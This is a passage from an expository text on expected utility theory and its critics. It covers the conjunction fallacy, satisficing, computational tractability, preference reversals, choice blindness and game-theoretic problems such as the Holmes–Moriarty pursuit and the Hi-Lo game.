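The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To make that reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate each description separately on a nine-point scale of likelihood, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. They also had different groups rate "a bank teller" and "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The two wordings describe the same event, but the average rating was 3.3 for the first and 3.9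 for the second. The theory attaches probabilities to events, so it doesn't allow a belief about the same event to change with the wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the answers by *representativeness*, meaning that people judge how well a description matches their picture of Linda and report that as its probability. Adding a detail can improve the match, but it cannot raise the probability. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

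Training in statistics helped in some versions of the problem. Among doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" when the two appeared in a list of eight descriptions. In a version that made the comparison more obvious, 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the same error.

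Students' judgements about Linda may not matter to someone who reads expected utility as a theory of choices, so Tversky and Kahneman also asked 60 students which description they would bet on to win $10. Of these, 56% chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller". The two bets pay differently only if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, in which case only "bank teller" wins. A maximiser could choose "feminist bank teller" without lowering her expected utility only if she were certain that this was not the case.

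A bet on rolls of a die closes that loophole. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and an experimenter would roll it 20 times. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green to the front of that sequence, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which looks more like the product of a mostly green die. These choices violate Savage's axioms whatever the students' utilities, as long as they understood the bets.

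The shorter sequence appears in about 12% of such games and the longer one in about 8%, so choosing the longer one cost a student only about a dollar on average. Interviews also suggested that few students had noticed that one sequence contained the other. When 88 other students read an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct one, much as Savage changed his mind about Allais's problem on reflection.

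Tversky and Kahneman conclude that judgements which break the conjunction rule cannot be expected to obey principles that assume it, including expected-utility maximisation. They acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not show how common incoherent beliefs are elsewhere.

### Coherent but absurd

A person whose probabilities obey every rule can still believe ridiculous things. If a cook is certain that eggs bought on a Tuesday are never rotten and she updates by Bayes' rule, even a foul smell from the bowl won't change her mind, because a prior of zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. She satisfies Savage's axioms just as well as a cook with sensible views about eggs.

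Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012), in *Rationality of belief*, argue that the axioms are therefore too weak to define rational belief. As they note in the working-paper version, economists distinguish rational from irrational beliefs in practice, but they can't do so with a test of internal consistency. Bayes' rule does not help to choose a prior, because it needs one to start from. Nor can the agent derive her prior from earlier experience in the state space that Gilboa and colleagues consider, which describes every possible source of uncertainty. Anything she could learn is already part of some state, so she needs a prior before she has learned anything.

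Critics also think the axioms are too strong. People often lack the information to settle on a single probability, and requiring them to do so isn't obviously more rational than letting them admit they don't know. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments, in which people avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

The first complaint weakens the defence that biased people may still be maximising expected utility. If the theory allows any coherent beliefs, evidence that people's beliefs are false cannot refute it, but it also can't predict whether the insurer will settle the claim unless we know what the insurer believes. Neither the axioms nor Bayes' rule explains why so many people say 80%.

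### Counting cases and drawing samples

The taxicab problem is much easier when stated in numbers of cabs. If there are 100 cabs, 15 Blue and 85 Green, the witness would call 12 of the Blue cabs and 17 of the Green cabs Blue. Of the 29 cabs he would call Blue, 12 are Blue. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people reason better with such *natural frequencies*, because people encounter counts of cases in experience and these counts already include the base rate.

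Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect on the conjunction fallacy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher estimate for the second question. When the questions instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and this fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

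These results suggest that people can grasp the conjunction rule. They give weaker support to expected utility as a description of behaviour, because a person who gives coherent answers about 100 men and incoherent ones about percentages has no single set of probabilities that covers both. A defender could reasonably use the theory where people learn from counted cases and be more cautious where they are given a percentage or a vivid description.

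Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a different reply in 2020, the *Bayesian sampler*. On their account, the mind contains coherent probabilities but cannot read them off. It has to estimate them by recalling or imagining cases, and it draws only a few. If none of four imagined cases is a bank teller, it would be rash to conclude that the probability is zero, so the mind adjusts the raw proportion towards one half. With N samples, of which k fit the description, the estimate is

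(k + b) / (N + 2b)

where b measures the strength of the adjustment. With b = 1 and four samples, an event whose true probability is 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.20, and one with a probability of 0.95 gets 0.80. The adjustment is sensible for a mind with so few samples, but it makes rare events seem too likely and common ones not likely enough.

Sampling also produces conjunction errors. Suppose the mind assigns a probability of 0.05 to Linda's being a bank teller and 0.04 to her being a feminist bank teller. If it draws separate samples for each, the less likely description will sometimes get the higher estimate by chance. With equal numbers of samples, this can't happen more than half the time, which is too seldom to explain the 85%. The model therefore allows for fewer samples for a two-part description, which is harder to imagine. With b = 1, eight samples for "bank teller" and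 four for "feminist bank teller", the average estimates are 0.14 and 0.19, and "feminist bank teller" gets the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

*What Comes to Mind* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2010) also derives conjunction errors from limited recall, but in its model, representativeness determines which cases a person recalls. This explains more directly why the description of Linda matters.

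The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Tversky and Kahneman quote the remark to reject it, because they see no coherent system of beliefs underneath the errors. The Bayesian sampler, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, is a precise version of Lindley's idea. Even if Zhu and colleagues are right, people have to act on their estimates. Someone who draws new samples for each question will make choices that no single set of probabilities fits, so the sampler's beliefs still depart from expected utility.

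If people estimate probabilities as the sampler does, those who think for longer should make fewer errors and fit the theory better, because the estimates approach the underlying probabilities as the number of samples grows. But Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two written arguments about Linda. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The first argument is correct, but 65% of the students found the second more convincing, and it is not clear how imagining more cases would have helped them.

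## The case from limited calculation and limited self-knowledge

Someone with accurate beliefs still has to turn them into a choice. Critics doubt that people can do the necessary calculation, and they also doubt that people know their own minds well enough to supply the utilities and probabilities. These doubts are separate, because a computer could do the calculation but would be little use to someone who couldn't tell it what she wanted.

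### Good enough

Herbert Simon made the case from limited calculation in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The standard theory requires an agent to be able to specify every possible outcome and give each one a payoff, a place in a consistent ranking and a probability. Simon found no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, in choices of any complexity. He admitted that introspection couldn't settle the matter, because the unconscious mind might be better at making decisions than the conscious mind.

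Simon estimated that from the middle of a chess game there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. In each of two positions he tried, he cut this to fewer than 100 by looking for a move that led to a clearly won position and exploring only the lines relevant to it.

Simon later called this kind of search *satisficing*. The agent looks until she finds an option that meets a set standard, her *aspiration level*, and takes it. One of his examples is a house seller who receives offers one at a time. Suppose she gets one offer a day for four days, each equally likely to be 12, 14, 16 or 18 (invented figures, in thousands of dollars). She must take the last offer if she has not sold by then. She decides that 16 is good enough. If the offers are 14, 16 and then 18, she sells on the second day, before the 18 arrives.

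A maximiser works backwards from the last day, when the average price is 15. On day three she should therefore accept 16 or 18 and refuse anything lower, which makes reaching day three worth 16. Reaching day two is then worth 16.5, so on day one she should hold out for 18. Her average price is 16.875. The satisficer, who needs no probabilities, averages 16.75, only $125 less.

Simon added that aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. A seller who wants 18 for the first two days and then settles for 16 does exactly as well as the maximiser. But this depends on her initial aspiration. A seller who thinks 14 is good enough gets just under 16 on average.

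A satisficer with a fixed standard can look like a maximiser who assigns utility 1 to any satisfactory price and 0 to any other. This description fails for a shopper who takes the first acceptable jar on a shelf, although she would prefer the next one if she compared them. Her purchase depends on the order of the jars, which no utility function over jars can represent. Unless her utility also reflects the effort of looking, her way of choosing departs from expected-utility maximisation.

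In 1956 Simon considered the role of the environment. He imagined a simple animal that wanders until it sees food and then heads straight for it. If each step has a 10% chance of bringing food into view, and the animal can take 50 steps before it starves, it fails to find food only about once in 200 searches. It needs no utility function because food is common enough for this simple rule to work.

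In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls a choice *substantively* rational if it suits the agent's goals in her circumstances, and *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The seller who accepts 16 on the first day follows a sensible procedure but makes a small substantive error. An economist can predict a substantively rational seller's choice from her goals and circumstances alone, but to predict the satisficer's choice he also needs to know how she searches.

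### Small worlds and unknown truths

Savage observed that following the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of her life, covering every possible state of the world. He called this ridiculous, saying that nobody could plan even a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore limited his theory to small worlds that an agent can survey in full.

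But an outcome in a small world is itself a gamble in a larger one. A cook's omelette is worth more if her guests arrive hungry. If hot weather rots eggs and reduces appetites, the same omelette is worth less when the egg is rotten than when it is good, so she can't give it one utility for both states. Savage wanted small worlds that would give the same answers as the larger world. He had no general rule for finding them and thought it a matter of judgement and experience, so the agent must make an important part of the decision before his theory applies.

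Even a small world can be too hard to think through. Probability theory requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Someone who has tried dividing 2,021 by 3, 7 and 11 might reasonably pay 0.4 for a bet that returns 1 if the number is prime. But 2,021 is 43 × 47, so the only coherent probability is 0 and she is certain to lose her 0.4. Savage noted that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with his theory, even if the work cost more than the prize.

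Bayes' rule describes how an agent learns from observation, but not how she learns by thinking, as when she works out that the factors of 2,021 are 43 and 47. The rule assumes that she already gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, and learning something with a probability of 1 changes none of her beliefs.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed judging an agent's probabilities against what she knows instead of against all logical truths. She may treat "2,021 is prime" as possible until she finds the number's factors, and she may know some premises without having drawn the conclusion that follows from them. A bookmaker who profits from these gaps has information she lacks, much as if he had already seen how a die landed. She can still average utilities, but she may give different probabilities to logically equivalent statements. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*,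 lists indifference between logically equivalent descriptions among the hidden assumptions of the standard model, so Hacking's agent does not fit that model.

### Why tractable choices come in pieces

Simon argued from a lack of evidence, whereas *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) uses computer science to prove a limit on what any procedure could do.

Suppose an agent faces many decisions with two options each. Three decisions can be combined in 8 ways, and fifty in over a quadrillion. She can avoid comparing all the combinations by *narrow bracketing*, which means making each decision without regard to the others, but this can leave her worse off. Say a coin will be tossed once, and she chooses which side wins her an apple and which side wins her a pear. She can eat only one fruit before the other spoils. If she picks heads for the apple and tails for the pear, she is guaranteed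 a fruit. But heads and tails are equally good for each fruit considered alone, so if she brackets narrowly, she may pick heads for both and go hungry if the coin lands tails.

Camara assumes that her choices obey the expected utility axioms and are *tractable*. This means that some computer program could make them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. He also begins by assuming symmetry, so that it doesn't matter which decision produces which result. He then proves that her utility function must be a sum,

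u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the result of decision i. An agent with this function loses nothing by bracketing, so her choices look just like those of someone who brackets. The proof relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP: some puzzles whose solutions are quick to check have no quick method of solution. Most computer scientists believe it. The argument goes like this for the fruit example:

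1. A cook plans a dinner of many dishes, each served hot or cold. Every guest makes two requests, such as "hot soup or cold fish", and is content if the cook meets at least one. The puzzle is to content as many guests as possible. Computer scientists call it MAX 2-SAT, and a quick method that worked in every case would prove the conjecture false.
2. Now turn the puzzle into gambles. Someone will draw one guest at random. For each dish, the agent chooses a "hot" ticket or a "cold" ticket. The hot-soup ticket yields an apple if the guest drawn had asked for hot soup, and every other dish has its own fruit.
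3. She can eat only one fruit, so her utility is 1 if she gets any and 0 if she gets none. Her expected utility is therefore the proportion of guests whom the corresponding dinner would content.
4. The tickets that maximise her expected utility spell out the best dinner. If she could always choose quickly, anyone could solve the puzzle quickly by offering her tickets.

The trick works because the value of one fruit depends on whether she has another. Camara shows that every symmetric utility function that is not a sum has some interaction of this kind. For some amounts a and b, with everything else held fixed,

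u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) ≠ u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …)

and any such interaction is enough to encode this puzzle or a close relative of it. A sum has no interactions, so she can make each decision alone.

Under this result, an investor who cares only about her total income has a tractable utility function only if she is indifferent to risk, because the function is a sum only if each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Friedman and Savage explained insurance and lottery tickets with a curved utility of wealth, which is intractable across many decisions. Camara also drops the symmetry assumption and, using a stronger conjecture, allows some interactions between decisions but limits how many. For example, for each place she could live, a person might plan her purchases of sunscreen and winter coats separately, and then choose the place.

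People do bracket. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices, one between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. However, two decisions have only four combinations, so intractability can't explain this mistake directly. At most, people were applying a habit that makes sense when there are many decisions.

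Camara's theorem likewise concerns how choices scale, not any single menu, for which a program could memorise the right answer. The hard cases might also be rare. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that a procedure that finds the best option 99% of the time still isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires finding it every time. That follows from the axioms, but Friedman asked only for good enough predictions, and 99% would probably have satisfied him.

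Someone short of time may do better by her own standards if she violates the axioms, despite the money-pump arguments for obeying them. For many goals, some quick methods that violate the axioms guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff. Under another standard conjecture, no quick method that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of that payoff.

### Simon's quarrel with the modellers

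In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that leading economists, including Friedman, had excluded the study of how people decide from economics. He was also unhappy with economists who studied limited rationality through theorems. In a December 1996 letter, which Rubinstein prints in part, Simon objected that the models in a draft of Rubinstein's book came from armchair reasoning. He added that the draft ignored decades of research in psychology and artificial intelligence, including computer programs that reproduced human problem-solving in detail. His own idea of limited rationality had come from watching the city government of Milwaukee draw up budgets. "At the moment we don't need more models," he wrote, and asked for evidence about which ones were worth building.

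Rubinstein answered that Simon thought the purpose of economic theory was to predict behaviour or give advice, while he himself thought it was to clarify the concepts people use when they think about economic life. He compared his models to those of mathematical logic, which don't predict how people argue. On this view, satisficing deserves study because it sounds like a reasonable part of decision-making, whether or not anyone has shown that it is common. He agreed that departures from the rational model need some basis in observation, but thought it was enough to confirm their basic ingredients.

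This is a fair defence of Rubinstein's book, but it leaves unanswered whether expected utility describes people. Answering that question requires the kind of evidence Simon asked for, and psychologists have collected a good deal of it on self-knowledge.

### Prices and choices

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, a safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

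Such a *preference reversal* is hard to reconcile with self-transparency, an agent's full and accurate access to her own preferences, beliefs and reasoning. If a student has a settled ranking of the two bets, at least one of her answers does not reflect it. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people asked to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little. On that account, the student may have no settled ranking and may instead form one that depends on the question.

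The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that preference reversal came from flaws in the experiments, such as the lack of real stakes. When participants chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them.

Other economists pointed out that the usual method of eliciting selling prices works only for people who obey the independence axiom. Someone with stable preferences that violate independence could therefore appear to reverse them. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a design that avoided this problem and still found reversals. They attributed about two-thirds of them to overpricing of the long shot alone, and only a tenth to cyclic preferences. Reversals fade when they cost subjects money. In another 1990 study, by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, most subjects stopped reversing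 their preferences after experimenters had profited from their inconsistency a few times.

### Reasons given afterwards

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they choose as they do. In one of their studies, 52 people in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Cues of this kind doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, but students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer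 a plausible cause for their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than it seems. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that each shopper saw only one arrangement, and the effect of position shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers looked from left to right and favoured the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then affect the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and a shopper who denied choosing a pair for its position would be largely right. Simon himself, with Anders Ericsson, argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while they work. They are less reliable when asked later for their reasons.

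In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people keep track of what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when suspicions they mentioned later were included. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. In a 2010 supermarket study with jam and tea, participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

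A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that people know why they chose something. They may still have had a reason at the time, and may be able to recover it. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer help participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen before they defended the swapped photograph. Detection of the swap rose from 33% to 80%.

### Where conscious access matters

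Defenders who claim only that people behave as if they maximise expected utility can accept most of these findings, because that claim doesn't require people to know why they choose as they do. The stockings were identical, so any choice among them was a best one, and the experimenters swapped the photographs only after participants had chosen. Preference reversals are harder to dismiss. A student who may be held to the selling price she names is making a choice when she names it, so the inconsistency is in her behaviour and not just in her account of it.

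Simon allowed that an unconscious process might do better than introspection suggests. That addresses doubts about self-knowledge but not about calculation, because Camara's result applies to any process, conscious or not. If someone's brain could quickly maximise a utility function with many interactions between decisions, however many decisions there were, we could use her choices to solve problems that our computers can't solve quickly.

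The as-if reply also fails when an agent has to state her preferences. Savage proposed to discover a person's preferences by asking her what she would do, which relies on her ability to predict her own choices. Suppose a student can't attend a sale of bets and sends a broker, telling him that the safe bet is worth $4 to her and the long shot $5. The two bets are selling at the same price, so he buys the long shot, although she would have picked the safe bet herself.

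Planning raises the same difficulty. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences avoided the first money pump by refusing the dealer's second offer, because she foresaw that she would accept the third. If she wrongly believes that she will refuse the third, she expects that accepting the second will leave her with two lumps and 8 coins. She prefers that to three lumps and 9 coins, so she accepts. When the third offer comes, she finds that she wants it, accepts it, and ends up with her original one-lump cup and 7 coins.

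## The case from beliefs that depend on one another

The coffee drinker had to predict only her own later choices to escape the money pump, but a hunter in the Stag Hunt has to predict someone who is trying to predict her. Critics argue that even if she calculated perfectly and knew her own preferences, she would have no maximisation problem of her own to solve. She needs the probability that the other hunter will go for the stag, but that depends on how likely he thinks she is to do so, and he is still working that out.

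### Holmes and Moriarty

Oskar Morgenstern raised this difficulty in 1935, nine years before he and von Neumann published their theory of games. His example comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, when he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes expects this, so he gets off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty rushes past towards Dover.

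A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury. Holmes might have foreseen that too and stayed on the train, in which case Moriarty should have gone to Dover after all. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not further knowledge, could end this chain of guesses.

He was criticising economists who assumed that everyone in a market has perfect foresight. Holmes and Moriarty cannot both have it, because Holmes would use it to avoid Moriarty and Moriarty would use it to catch Holmes. In 1937 Friedrich Hayek defended a weaker condition for equilibrium: each person must be right about the things that matter to his own plan, including other people's actions. That may be reasonable for a market, but Holmes and Moriarty cannot meet even this condition by each settling on a station, because whichever stations they pick, one of them would change his mind if he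 knew the other's choice.

### Crusoe and the trader

In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern made the point more generally by comparing Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with someone who trades. When Crusoe decides how to use his time and goods, he controls everything that affects the result except things like the weather, to which he can assign probabilities. His problem may be hard, but it is an ordinary maximisation problem. The trader's result also depends on what other people do, each of whom is also trying to maximise something they only partly control. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems".

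They argued that other people's choices, unlike the weather Crusoe faces, could not "be described by statistical assumptions", because those people are guided by rational principles just as the trader is. Crusoe does not make rain less likely by expecting it and covering his grain. But if a trader expects his rival to charge 10 and so plans to charge 9, a rival who can follow that reasoning may not charge 10.

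Later game theorists went back to treating other players' acts as uncertain events while still assuming that those players are rational. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, doubts that treating an opponent's acts as if they were states of nature is compatible with recognising that the opponent is rational in the same sense as oneself.

### Solving the Holmes game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution was that each man should leave his choice to chance, with carefully chosen odds. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs they gave Moriarty, which Holmes tries to keep as low as possible:

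| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes stays on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes. If Moriarty goes to Dover while Holmes is at Canterbury, he gets 0, because Holmes is alive but still in England.

Each man prepares for the worst. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* illustrates this with a way of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. The cutter expects to be left with the smaller piece, so he makes it as large as he can by cutting the cake in half.

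Suppose that Moriarty goes to Dover with probability m. If Holmes stays on the train, Moriarty expects 100m − 50(1 − m) = 150m − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty expects 100(1 − m). The first amount rises with m and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at m = 3/5, where both are 40. For any other m, Holmes could choose a station that left Moriarty with less than 40 on average. By the same reasoning, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 3/5, because Moriarty then expects 40 wherever he goes.

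Holmes and Moriarty both end up in Dover with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 24%, and both in Canterbury with the same probability, so Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes escapes to the Continent 16% of the time. The remaining 36% of the time, he is safe in Canterbury while Moriarty is in Dover, as in Conan Doyle's story.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern complained in a footnote that the story was misleading, because Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. Carter replies that Holmes ends up either dead or alive, and takes the remark as a sign that they had not fully understood their own theory. That seems harsh, because 48% is the right probability of Holmes's death before Holmes or Moriarty has made his random choice. Carter is right, though, that the story contains no mistake.

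Because this solution makes the outcome random, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed a way to value gambles. According to Carter, they developed expected utility theory for this purpose. So their axioms were introduced as part of a theory that was not supposed to treat other people's choices like the weather.

Randomising stops the chain of guesses, because neither man gains by working out the other's odds. But it only partly answers Morgenstern's 1935 objection, because reasoning determines the odds while something arbitrary, such as drawing a card, still has to pick the station.

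Von Neumann and Morgenstern's advice to randomise also makes each man ignore what he believes about the other. If Holmes has good reason to think that Moriarty will go to Dover with probability 0.9, he can reduce Moriarty's expected payoff to 10 by getting off at Canterbury, whereas randomising leaves it at 40. An expected-utility maximiser with that belief would get off at Canterbury, and Kadane and Larkey thought that players should act on their beliefs in this way. The advice to randomise best suits a player who has no such belief or doesn't trust it.

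### When interests are not opposed

The theorem behind this solution applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With three players, two can combine against the third. In *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, Colman (2003) gives the example of three people who divide a sum of money by majority vote. If the sum is 12, an equal split gives each of them 4, but two of them can vote for 6 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer 7 to one of them and keep 5. Whoever loses out can always make a new offer, so any division can be outvoted.

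Preparing for the worst can be a mistake when two players' interests are not opposed. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes for hares gets at least 1, whereas one who goes for the stag may get 0, so a cautious hunter chooses hares. If both are cautious, each gets 1, although they could have had 3 each by hunting the stag together. Holmes has to assume the worst because Moriarty gains by bringing it about, but the hunters have no such motive. If one goes for the stag, the other gets 3 by joining in and only 2 by going for hares.

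A game of pure conflict may also have several equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoffs, and each player can safely play her part in any of them. That is not true in the Stag Hunt, where a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

Talking beforehand may not help either. A hunter is better off if the other one hunts the stag, whatever he plans to do himself. He gets 3 instead of 0 if he also hunts the stag, and 2 instead of 1 if he hunts hares. Aumann pointed out in 1990, about a game with this structure, that a player would therefore promise to hunt the stag whether or not he meant it, so his promise gives the other hunter no information.

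The Hi-Lo game is simpler, because the players have the same interests and neither option is safer. Two people separately choose High or Low. They get nothing unless they match, and both prefer to match on High.

| Hi-Lo | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Choose High | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Choose Low | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Almost anyone would choose High, but that answer is hard to derive from the theory. Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each chooses High with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2. The method that solved the Holmes game gives this mixed answer, because choosing High with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 2 whatever the other player does. Players who follow it choose the worse option two-thirds of the time, and on average they do worse than if both had chosen Low.

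Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that when people's interests run parallel, their situation is closer to an ordinary maximum problem. Hi-Lo would be a trivial maximum problem if one person chose both acts, but when two people choose separately, perfectly parallel interests are not enough to produce the obvious answer.

### Colman's argument

Colman argues that in a game, expected-utility maximisation is undefined until a player assumes something about what the others will do. If q is the probability that the other player chooses High, High is worth 6q and Low is worth 3(1 − q), so High is better when q is above 1/3. The formula works given a value for q, but Colman asks how a rational player could arrive at that value.

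Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality, so whatever one player can deduce, the others can deduce too. In Hi-Lo, this makes the players' reasoning circular. Each player has a reason to choose High only if they have a reason to expect the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position. So neither can derive a reason to choose High, even though both know that choosing it together would be better for both.

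Colman takes this argument from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who had applied it to games in which one option merely stands out. In one such game, two people win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". When the economist Thomas Schelling tried this informally, 86% of people said "heads", so about three-quarters of pairs would match, compared with half if everyone answered at random. Most people asked to meet a stranger at an unspecified time choose noon. Schelling called such answers *focal points*. Gilbert argued that the prominence of "heads" gives a rational player no reason to say it unless she already expects the other player to be guided by it. She did not deny that people use focal points successfully.

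One reply is that players should choose High because its best payoff is higher than Low's and its worst is no lower. Colman tests this by changing a single payoff, so that the second player gets 7 if he chooses Low while the first chooses High. Low is now better for him whatever the first player does. She can predict that he will choose it, so she should choose Low too. But her own payoffs have not changed, so the reply still implies that she should choose High.

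Another reply is that a player who knows nothing about the other player should treat his two options as equally likely. High is then worth 3 to her and Low 1.5, so she chooses High. Colman objects that the other player can follow this reasoning too and will then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that he was equally likely to choose either.

This objection is less damaging than it looks, because a player could treat the even odds as a first guess, revise it as she thought about the other player's response, and still choose High. But her choice depends on the first guess. If she began by thinking that he would choose High with probability 1/4, Low would be worth 2.25 and High only 1.5. She would choose Low, he would foresee this and choose Low, and her reasoning would settle just as firmly on the worse equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality gives her no reason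 to prefer one first guess to the other. Researchers using level-k models deal with this by assuming a starting point and then testing it against what people do.

In 1988, Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten instead assumed that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, rational players will choose it. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but Colman points out that it is an extra principle about groups of players, which nobody has derived from the rationality of each player.

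A defender of Savage could reply that the cook also needs a probability from outside the theory, yet nobody says that her expected utility is undefined. If a player believes that the other will choose High with probability 0.9, she should choose High. This is a good reply to the claim that she has nothing to maximise. But the cook can learn from experience how often eggs are rotten, and whether an egg is rotten doesn't depend on what it expects her to do, since it expects nothing. Two strangers playing Hi-Lo once have no record of each other's choices, and if each tries to predict the other by asking what a rational player would do, she faces the same problem she was trying to solve. Colman's argument therefore counts mainly against deriving the players' beliefs from the game and their rationality alone. Players who have beliefs from another source can still maximise expected utility.

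### Reasoning as a team

Robert Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach proposed that players sometimes ask "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" In *team reasoning*, a player looks for the combination of acts that is best for the group and then does her part in it. The best combination is for both players to choose High in Hi-Lo and to hunt the stag in the Stag Hunt.

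Caring more about each other would not have the same effect as team reasoning, which changes how people reason. If both players in Hi-Lo cared only about their total payoff, each would value matching on High at 12 and matching on Low at 6. Doubling the payoffs does not change the structure of the game, so the players' reasoning would still be circular. A team reasoner escapes the circle because she compares whole combinations of acts before she considers her own. She may assign probabilities to what the other player will do, but she does not choose by maximising her own expected utility given those probabilities, so team reasoning is a non-expected-utility model of choice.

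The difference is clearest when team reasoning goes against a player's own interest. If the drivers in Chicken want the highest total payoff, they should both yield, for a total of 12. If an expected-utility maximiser were certain that the other driver would yield, it would drive on to get 7 instead of 6, but a team reasoner would still yield.

Bacharach allowed for the chance that some people in the group do not reason as a team. Suppose that each hunter is a team reasoner with probability 0.3 and otherwise hunts hares, and that the team wants the highest total payoff. The total is 6 if both hunt the stag and 2 otherwise. Telling team reasoners to hunt the stag can therefore raise the total and never lowers it. But a team reasoner who follows this advice can expect only 0.9, while she could expect 1.3 from hunting hares. Sugden's version is less demanding, because a person has reason to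 do her part only if she can be confident that the others will do theirs.

Explaining that confidence brings back the original problem. A player in Hi-Lo who reasons as a member of a team gets nothing if the other reasons as an individual and chooses Low. If she should adopt team reasoning only when she expects him to, and the same is true of him, they are back in Gilbert's circle. Bacharach could avoid this because he thought people come to see themselves as part of a group and then reason as its members, rather than choosing team reasoning for its payoff. He suggested that this is more likely when people notice that they have a common interest and might fail to achieve it by reasoning separately.

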